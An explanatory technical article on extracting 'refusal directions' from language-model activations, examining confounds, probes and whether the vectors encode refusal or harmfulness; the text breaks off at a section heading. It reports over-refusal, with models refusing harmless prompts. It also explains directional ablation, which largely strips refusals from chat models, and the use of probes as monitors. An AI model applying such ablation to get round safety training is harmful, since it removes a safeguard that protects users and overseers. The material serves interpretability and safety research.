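# Methodological pitfalls in extracting refusal directions from contrastive prompt sets

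## What is a refusal direction and how is it extracted?

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a phishing scam, usually with a stock reply like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Developers train this behaviour into a model after it has learned to predict text. They don't write an explicit rule for the model to look up, so whatever determines whether it answers or refuses is somewhere in its internal numbers.

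A refusal direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that researchers say controls whether a model refuses a request. They compute it by running the model on two sets of prompts, usually harmful requests and harmless ones, and comparing the model's internal states on the two. These are called contrastive prompt sets because they are meant to differ in only one property. In practice they differ in several, and an unintended difference, called a confound, can end up in the vector.

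*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) sets out the method that later work still follows. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu et al., 2026) uses it almost unchanged.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of typically several thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers (18 in the small model Gemma 2B and 80 in Llama-3 70B). Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not the reverse. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector.

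This running vector is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a shared channel through which parts of the model exchange information. Its value for the token at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$ is an activation, written $x_i^{(l)}$.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, so researchers instead look for directions, which are fixed combinations of all the numbers. The idea owes a lot to older work on word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector separates male words from their female counterparts. If a concept has a direction like this, the projection of an activation onto the direction (how far the activation reaches along it) measures how strongly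 the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation strengthens the concept.

That is the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds some of the time. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle. They also describe a case where the result depended on how researchers defined the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, classifiers for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation makes sense only relative to a particular model, a place in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For refusal, most of the difficulty comes from the dataset.

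### Where in the prompt to look

Every token has its own activation at every layer, so extracting a refusal direction requires choosing which tokens to measure. A chat model receives each message inside a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. Arditi and colleagues measure only at the post-instruction tokens, which are the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. In Gemma's template, these are a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another line break.

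This choice of token position is sensible because attention can by then draw on the whole request, and the model is about to begin its answer. The token there is also the same for every prompt, so any difference between activations must come from the tokens before it.

### The extraction, step by step

Arditi and colleagues first draw 128 harmful training prompts at random from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three collections of dangerous or abusive requests that researchers use to test safety training. They take another 32 harmful prompts for validation from HarmBench, leaving out requests that need extra context or concern copyright. The harmless prompts, 128 for training and 32 for validation, come from Alpaca, a general dataset of everyday instructions. No prompt appears in more than one split. The researchers also drop harmful validation prompts that the model seems likely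 to answer and harmless ones that it seems likely to refuse.

Next they run the model on the training prompts, record the activations and average them. For each layer $l$ and each post-instruction position $i$:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

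$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $t$ is a prompt, $D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two training sets, and $|D|$ is the number of prompts in a set, 128 for both. $\mu$ is the average activation on harmful prompts, and $\nu$ is the average on harmless ones. Their difference $r$, the difference-in-means vector, points from the harmless average to the harmful average, and its length is the distance between them.

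Each pair of layer and token position has one such vector. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so the researchers have 160 candidates from which to choose one.

To choose a direction, they need a quick way to tell whether the model is about to refuse. Each model opens its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They add up the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens as the first of its reply, and convert the total $P$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. A value above zero means that a refusal is more likely than not.

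Each candidate is then tested on the validation prompts. Adding it to the model's activations on harmless prompts must raise the average log-odds of refusal above zero. Removing it from those activations must leave the model's next-token probabilities nearly unchanged, with an average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) below 0.1. The candidate must also come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output could stop refusals simply by blocking the word "I". Of the candidates that meet these requirements, the refusal direction is the one whose removal gives the lowest log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts.

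The averaging step therefore uses labels for harm, and the researchers consider refusal only when they choose among the resulting candidates. Choosing the best of 160 candidates also carries a statistical risk.

The location of the chosen vector varies considerably between models. It comes from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. In nine of the 13 models, it comes from the last token before the reply, and in the other four from a slightly earlier token. The margins on the test of adding the vector to harmless prompts also vary widely. The vector for Llama-3 8B scored 7.681, while the one for Llama-3 70B barely passed with 0.126.

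### Taking the direction out and putting it in

The tests above rely on two operations. Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

In this formula, $x$ is an activation, $x'$ is the activation that replaces it, and $\hat{r}$ is the vector $r$ rescaled to length one. The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the projection of $x$ onto the direction. The formula multiplies this number by $\hat{r}$ and subtracts the resulting vector from $x$. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the projection is 3 and ablation leaves $(0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues do this for every token at every layer, both before and after attention, so that no later layer can reintroduce the direction.

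Activation addition is a form of steering, which means changing what a model does by changing its activations. It is simpler:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

The researchers add the vector only at layer $l$, where they extracted it, but they add it to every token. They keep its original length, whereas ablation uses only its direction. At the position where they measured $r$, adding it moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, because $\nu + r = \mu$.

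A preview post from the same group, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, explains the reasoning behind this pair of operations most clearly. Its hypothesis was that many kinds of harmful request lead to one intermediate feature, a sort of "should refuse" signal, which then causes the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusals and injecting it should cause them.

### The original result

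Both predictions held. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and ablation made refusals rare. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the vector produced refusals on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three benefits of yoga, it replied that such information could be dangerous.

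A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" anywhere. A second measure used Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful text. Under ablation, Llama-3 8B refused 1% of the time, but Llama Guard 2 rated 15% of its replies safe. The two measures can differ because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one of the modified models explained that the Earth is round.

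All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the "single direction" of the title has not held up as a complete account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction from each of 11 prompt sets. Some sets contained unsafe requests, and others contained requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or beyond its abilities. The direction depended on the prompt set. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Still, adding any one of them raised refusals in much the same way, on harmful and benign prompts alike.

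Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof rather than a study of the best way to extract a direction. They also write that the meaning of the vector remains unclear. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Probes, the other way to get a direction

Difference-in-means has a close relative. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless. The usual kind is logistic regression, which computes

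$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The weight vector $w$ is then the probe's direction, and projecting a new activation onto it gives a score. A difference-in-means vector can serve as a probe too. One simply projects onto $r$.

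Logistic regression and difference-in-means can give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression fits $w$ to all the training activations, while difference-in-means uses only the two averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives an example in which true and false statements differ along one direction, and the statements also vary along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature. Difference-in-means recovers the truth direction, but only because the second feature varies independently of truth in this example. We can't assume the same independence when one set of prompts comes from AdvBench and the other from Alpaca.

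Marks and Tegmark found that the difference-in-means direction for truth was about as accurate as logistic regression and better at changing the model's outputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that this does not always hold for other behaviours. In Llama-3.1 8B, logistic regression was better at detection and difference-in-means was better at steering for both deception and recognising high-stakes situations. The results were reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, but this seemed to be partly due to the data.

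### What people want it for

One use is monitoring conversations with a probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost of running a service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect cyberattack requests at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model monitor, and Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes in Gemini. The paper also reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

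Refusal directions can also be used to repair a model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for medicine or law can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, and Chhabra and colleagues use the original model's refusal direction to restore them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a way to protect the relevant structure during fine-tuning. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) applies directions extracted from text to models that also accept other kinds of input.

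All of this depends on the vector representing refusal, or at least harm, which in turn depends on the 256 training prompts. Arditi and colleagues give a few examples from each set. The harmful prompts ask about breaking into a building, running a phishing scam, writing a computer virus and hacking an online exam. The harmless ones ask for the syntax of "John loves to swim", a Memorial Day speech, two benefits of going to college and the number of hours a person should sleep. The two lists certainly differ in harmfulness, but they may also differ in other ways.

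## What does subtracting two averages measure?

Subtracting one average activation from another removes what the two prompt sets have in common on average and leaves everything else in the vector, whether or not it relates to refusal. In an image-generation example from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), the prompts behind an "age" direction contrasted young women with old men, and steering along it changed people's gender as well as their age.

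### The additive model

Suppose that the activation for a prompt $t$ is a sum of parts:

$$x(t) = b + a_{\text{ref}}(t)\,u_{\text{ref}} + a_{\text{top}}(t)\,u_{\text{top}} + a_{\text{len}}(t)\,u_{\text{len}} + \dots + \varepsilon(t)$$

The baseline $b$ is the same for every prompt. Each $u$ is a unit vector for one property, such as refusal, topic or length, and each $a(t)$ is the prompt's position along that axis. The noise $\varepsilon(t)$ is everything else specific to the prompt. A single number can't fully describe topic, so the topic axis here means the direction from the usual topics of the harmless set to those of the harmful set.

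Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

$$r = \Delta_{\text{ref}}\,u_{\text{ref}} + \Delta_{\text{top}}\,u_{\text{top}} + \Delta_{\text{len}}\,u_{\text{len}} + \dots + (\bar\varepsilon_{\text{harmful}} - \bar\varepsilon_{\text{harmless}})$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average of $a$ over the harmful prompts minus its average over the harmless ones. The baseline cancels. Every property whose average differs between the sets contributes a term, and nothing in the formula favours refusal over the others. The labels only decide which prompts go into which average.

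This model assumes the linear representation hypothesis, but the problem would remain without that assumption, because anything that shifts one average and not the other also shifts $r$.

### A worked example

In a simplified example without noise, the axes for refusal, topic and prompt length are perpendicular, every harmless prompt is at $(0, 0, 0)$, and every harmful one is at $(2, 3, 1)$. The difference-in-means vector is then $(2, 3, 1)$, with a magnitude of $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.74.

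Projecting the prompts onto this vector gives 0 for every harmless prompt and 3.74 for every harmful one. A cutoff halfway between, at 1.87, separates the sets perfectly. Yet the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal axis is only

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+3^2+1^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.53$$

Its cosine with the topic axis is higher, about 0.80. You can't tell this from the perfect score, because refusal and topic always vary together in these two sets.

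The projection can misclassify prompts whose harmfulness doesn't match their length and topic. A long, innocent question about how banks detect phishing might sit at $(0, 3, 1)$. Its projection is 2.67, well above the cutoff, although the model has no reason to refuse. A short harmful request on an everyday topic might sit at $(2, 0, 0)$. Its projection is 1.07, which is below the cutoff, so it is classified as harmless.

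If the topics are matched so that both sets have the same average on the topic axis, the vector becomes $(2, 0, 1)$ and its cosine with refusal rises to $2/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.89. The cutoff moves to 1.12. The phishing question now scores 0.45 and the harmful request 1.79, so both are classified correctly. The cosine is still below 1 because the sets differ in length, and real prompts are much harder to match than these three-number examples.

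The refusal and topic axes in a real model may not be perpendicular. If they met at 60 degrees, the cosine between the unmatched vector and the refusal axis would be 0.78 instead of 0.53, even though the sets would differ in topic just as much. Nobody has the true refusal axis, so this cosine can't be measured in a real model.

One way to address this is to introduce a confound deliberately. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models towards subjects such as dog training or islands. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. Their steering vector was the average activation for the target concept minus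 the average over all concepts, a method closely related to difference-in-means.

With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to topic could be at most 0.53. The steering score, which combines the presence of the concept with relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the known topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic skew almost certainly caused the drop. A skew of 90% is severe, but a list of dangerous requests and a list of everyday instructions could easily be even more skewed.

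In the worst case, the intended property and the confound coincide completely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, success almost always meant the answer "contradiction" and failure meant "entailment", so a vector that contrasts successes with failures will mostly capture a preference for one answer. Principal component analysis, another way of extracting a direction from the same activations, had the same problem. Steering with the direction it found lowered accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

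### What more prompts can fix

More prompts reduce noise. If the noise along some axis has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the difference between two averages of $n$ prompts each has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. That is $\sigma/8$ for 128 prompts per set and $\sigma/80$ for 12,800, but the topic difference in the example is 3 in both cases.

A vector can therefore stabilise as examples are added and still represent the wrong thing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how quickly vectors stabilise in Llama-2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets that each target one behaviour. For each dataset, it compared vectors from random subsets with the difference-in-means vector from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

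The same thesis extracted vectors for each behaviour using seven prompt formats, which varied in whether the prompt included an instruction, a few worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour in different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this variation probably comes from reading the activations before the answer in some formats and at the answer in others. No format steered the model clearly better than the rest, so steering performance could not be used to identify the right vector.

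Two of the formats converged especially fast, with cosines above 0.95 from only ten pairs in most datasets. Both opened with an instruction that encouraged the behaviour in the positive prompts and discouraged it in the negative ones. The wording of the instruction differs in much the same way in every pair, and a consistent difference in wording would converge just as quickly, so fast convergence doesn't by itself show that the signal is clean.

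Varying the topics of the prompts helps if it is done in both sets. A harmful set that covers fraud, drugs and hacking dilutes each topic, but it leaves whatever the topics share, such as a vocabulary of crime. Topic cancels out only when the harmless set has the same average on the topic axis. Any remaining topic difference is then random, and adding prompts reduces it.

*The Geometry of Truth* gives an example of how to arrange such a cancellation. Among statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", true ones tend to be more probable as text. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigned to the statement was 0.85. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still ends in a likely word. Training on both kinds of statement together partly cancels the effect of text probability, while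 truth keeps the same sign in both.

### How a trained probe differs

Difference-in-means weights each axis by the gap between the averages. A trained probe weights features by how well they predict the label, and this also depends on how much the prompts vary within each set. The effect is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis, a classic type of probe with the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} r$$

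where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the sets. If the axes vary independently, this amounts to dividing each gap by the variance along that axis.

Suppose the gaps for refusal, topic and length are still 2, 3 and 1, but prompts within each set vary with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probe's weights are then $2/4 = 0.5$, $3/1 = 3$ and $1/0.25 = 4$. Length has the smallest gap but gets the largest weight because it varies least. The cosine between the probe and the refusal axis is 0.10. If we swap the standard deviations of refusal and length, the weights become 8, 3 and 0.25, and the cosine rises to 0.94. Difference-in-means gives a cosine of 0.53 in both cases.

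A probe can thus match the intended feature much more closely than difference-in-means does, or give that feature almost no weight. Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but it carries the same risk. If topic alone predicts the label, a probe can reach perfect accuracy with almost no weight on refusal.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out how the two approaches are connected. They study linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

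$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those activations, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. With a very strong penalty, the variance stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariance. When the target is a label for one of two sets, that is the difference-in-means direction.

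They tested this on Llama-2 7B with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error, 0.067, against 0.25 for the penalised probe that worked best in interventions. Some of that advantage must be overfitting, because they measured the error on the training data. They then replaced each activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from a person born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer moved to that decade. The intervention error for the unpenalised probe was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The penalised probe reduced it to 7.1.

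This is a good reason to distrust an unpenalised probe as a guide to what the model uses. Penalising the probe doesn't fix confounds, though, because a confound with a large gap between the sets also has a large covariance with the label. Emneby and colleagues also found that interventions worked less well again once the penalty passed a certain strength.

The two methods also disagree on ordinary language data. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, looked for a direction that separates rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3 70B. Two kinds of trained probe, logistic regression and a support vector machine, found almost the same direction. The cosine similarity between the difference-in-means vector and the probe directions was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter questions and about 0.5 on Reddit questions. On the Reddit data,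 the trained probes were only slightly more accurate than the difference-in-means vector, so accuracy gave little basis for choosing between the directions.

### Detecting a concept without examples of it

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows how well a probe can perform by relying on confounds. The experiments use ResNet50, an image classifier, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. For horses, for example, they then collected 50 false positives, images without a horse that the probe had labelled as horses. They trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without horses, and tested it on images of horses.

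The second probe had no horses in its training data. Across the 148 objects, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

The 0.62 partly results from how the false positives were selected, since they are all images that score highly on the first probe. Some of them may also resemble the object. For dogs, many seem to have been other animals, and it's hard to call the features of a living animal irrelevant to dogs. For cars, the false positives tended to show roads and buildings, which fits the idea of a confound much better.

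A second test replaced the background of each test image with a random one. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for difference-in-means. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could explain some of the drop. Even the best method, which used object outlines in training, reached only 61% accuracy on these images.

More training images improved the logistic regression probes but not difference-in-means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that averaging explains this. If a confound appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely moves the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that exception. A few prompts that break the link between topic and harm may therefore improve a probe more than they improve a difference-in-means vector.

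### What Belrose's result guarantees

Arditi and colleagues write that difference-in-means "effectively isolates key feature directions", and they take the technique's name from a blog post by Belrose (2023) for EleutherAI, an AI research group. The post proves a theorem in favour of difference-in-means, but the theorem doesn't show that the technique isolates a feature.

Belrose starts from the premise that our labels may not match the concept the model uses. For instance, we might label statements true or false while the model relies on something merely correlated with truth. Let $\eta(x) = \beta^{\top}x + \alpha$ be the best linear predictor of the model's concept. We don't know $\beta$, and we assume only that $\eta$ predicts our labels better than a constant guess.

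It follows that $\beta^{\top}\delta > 0$, where $\delta$ is the difference in means. If $\beta^{\top}\delta$ were zero or negative, the average score $\eta$ would be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones. The usual loss functions are convex, so spreading scores around their average never lowers the expected loss. With the averages equal or in the wrong order, a constant guess would therefore do at least as well, which contradicts the assumption.

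Suppose we want to increase $\eta$ by adding a vector of fixed length to the activations. If we knew $\beta$, we would add a multiple of it. Since we don't, Belrose looks for the direction with the best worst case, which is $\delta$. Any direction that isn't parallel to $\delta$ has a component perpendicular to it, and some possible $\beta$ points so strongly against that component that the edit decreases $\eta$. Adding $\delta$ always increases $\eta$, though possibly not by much.

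The theorem is useful when labels are somewhat inaccurate, but it applies equally to every predictor that does better than a constant guess, including predictors of a confound. In the example with gaps of 2, 3 and 1, the label records which list a prompt came from. Refusal, topic and length each predict that label, so the theorem guarantees that adding the vector increases topic and length as well as refusal. The increases are 2 for refusal, 3 for topic and 1 for length.

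The post also cites a related erasure result, that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to remove all linear information about a two-valued label. A follow-up post from EleutherAI extends the worst-case argument to erasure. The guarantee again concerns the label. Ablating the example's vector moves the harmful prompts from $(2, 3, 1)$ to $(0, 0, 0)$, which makes the lists indistinguishable but removes topic and length along with refusal. The short harmful request at $(2, 0, 0)$ moves only to about $(1.43, -0.86, -0.29)$, so it keeps 71% of its refusal component and gains negative topic and length components.

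## Does the contrast measure refusal or harmfulness?

Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. Contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones therefore varies both the harmfulness of the request and whether the model refuses it. The resulting vector could represent either one or a mixture. A monitor using a vector that only tracks refusal would miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

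### Four groups of prompts

Models make mistakes in both directions. They answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, declined to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. Sorting prompts by both properties gives four groups. Suppose that harmfulness shifts the average activation by a vector $h$, refusal shifts it by a vector $f$, and nothing else differs. With a baseline $b$, the averages are:

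| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | $b + h + f$ | $b + h$ |
| **Harmless** | $b + f$ | $b$ |

Subtracting answered harmful prompts from refused harmful prompts, which are in the same row, isolates refusal and leaves $f$. Subtracting answered harmless prompts from answered harmful prompts, which are in the same column, isolates harmfulness and leaves $h$. The usual contrast subtracts answered harmless prompts from refused harmful prompts, which differ in both row and column, so it leaves $h + f$.

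Real prompt sets mix these groups a little. If a model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful prompts and $q$ of the harmless ones, the difference-in-means vector is

$$r = h + (p - q)\,f$$

Llama-3 8B refused 95% of harmful prompts in the original study. If it refused almost no harmless ones, the extracted direction $r$ is about $h + 0.95f$, where $h$ is the harmfulness component and $f$ is the refusal component. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't change these proportions. The selection step can't separate the two components either, because filtering the validation prompts leaves almost only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers.

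### Two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by comparing two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last post-instruction token. Attention lets both positions draw on the whole request. The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

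Models refuse less often when the post-instruction tokens are missing and the reply starts right after the instruction. On AdvBench, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal decision therefore seems to form at the post-instruction tokens, although all three models still refused most harmful prompts without them.

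Next they computed two cluster centres for each layer and position, the average activation on refused harmful prompts and the average on answered harmless ones. They scored other activations by

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A positive score means that $x$ is closer to the refused harmful prompts than to the accepted harmless ones. Accepted harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts are the informative cases, because a score that tracks harmfulness would have the opposite sign from one that tracks refusal.

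At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the models answered mostly scored positive and harmless prompts that they refused mostly scored negative, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last post-instruction token, both signs flipped and the activations grouped by refusal. The flip appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

However, the groups came from different datasets, which weakens half of the result. The refused harmful prompts came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. With the full template, the models refused nearly every prompt in those two datasets, so Zhao and colleagues also used Sorry-Bench, a broader collection with 44 categories of unsafe request, to find harmful prompts that the models answered. For the last instruction token, they counted a prompt as answered if the models answered it without the post-instruction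 tokens, and such prompts were easier to find in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The answered harmful prompts may therefore have resembled the refused ones at that token partly because more of them came from the same datasets.

The refused harmless prompts are better evidence. They came from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words such as "kill", and so did some of the answered harmless prompts. This shared source should have kept the two groups close at both positions, but at the post-instruction token the refused harmless prompts were closer to the refused harmful ones.

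The same paper's classifier, which uses activations at the last instruction token, correctly labelled between 78.5% and 100% of refused XSTest questions as harmless, depending on the model. Among Sorry-Bench requests that the models had answered, it labelled 93.9% as harmful for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Some of these requests may be only mildly harmful, since the harm detector Llama Guard 3 flagged just 37% to 59% of them. Even so, the evidence that the last instruction token encodes harmfulness independently of refusal is much weaker for answered harmful prompts than for refused harmless ones.

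Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1 8B harmless prompts that set ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. When the model refused one of these prompts, its activation at the final token lay among those of answered prompts for the same task, not among those of refused harmful prompts. This is in tension with the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found at the post-instruction token. The score $s$ only compares how close an activation is to two centres, so the activation can be slightly closer to one while being far from both, which might explain part of the disagreement. The prompts also differ, since XSTest consists of stand-alone questions.

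Maskey and colleagues also extracted one direction from refused harmful prompts and another from refused harmless prompts, subtracting the average activation for answered harmless prompts in both cases. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 at layer 17. In the additive model, these directions are $h + f$ and $f$, respectively. If $h$ and $f$ were perpendicular, a cosine of 0.41 would mean that harmfulness shifts the activation about 2.2 times as far as refusal does. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the prompts also differ in task and source. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of refused prompt even in the earliest layers, but Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have relied on surface differences between the datasets.

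### Steering with either direction

Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means to extract a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusal in these models but isn't always enough to cause it.

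If a model refuses because it represents the prompt as harmful, adding a pure harmfulness vector to its activations will also produce refusals. Using activation addition to induce refusals on harmless prompts, a standard test for a refusal direction, therefore doesn't distinguish $h$ from $f$.

To get around this, Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task, in which recognising harm should lead to an affirmative answer. The prompt describes what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model should answer correctly.

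In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests turned many answers from "No" into "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 and other wordings of the question gave similar results.

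The most natural explanation for these answers is that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request. If it were just a weaker refusal direction, it should have pushed the answers towards "No". It also can't be a general push towards agreement, because it makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

The refusal direction's role in this task is less clear. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. On this view, a model steered towards refusal should decline the question, so a plain "No" might count against the claim that the direction controls refusal.

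The authors replied that "refusal rate" in this task means the share of "No" answers, and that "refusal direction" is mainly a name for what the direction does. They said it makes the model output words that express refusal, in a form that depends on the context, and that this may be shallower than a real decision to decline. They agreed that the difference deserves study. They also said that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the outputs could be mixed, with the model sometimes declining and sometimes still answering something like "No".

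The objection seems right about the refusal direction, since the task can't distinguish a refusal signal from a general tendency towards negative replies. It doesn't affect the finding that the harmfulness direction changes "No" to "Certainly".

Another problem is that Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, to change how the model read the request. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the post-instruction ones. This difference could partly explain the opposite effects. A further experiment partly addresses the problem by extracting directions at several positions and adding all of them to the tokens before the question. The direction from the last instruction token flipped the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

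The result has only partly replicated. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on Llama that compared the direction with random vectors of the same length, it flipped no answers and pushed replies towards "safe".

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more by type of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the reply inversion task, subtracting that category's own direction changed 100% of answers to "No", while subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32%. Zhao and colleagues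 interpret this as a fine-grained representation of harm. But each category also has its own topic, and a contrast with general harmless prompts leaves that topic in the vector, so the results could partly reflect topic.

### How much a low cosine shows

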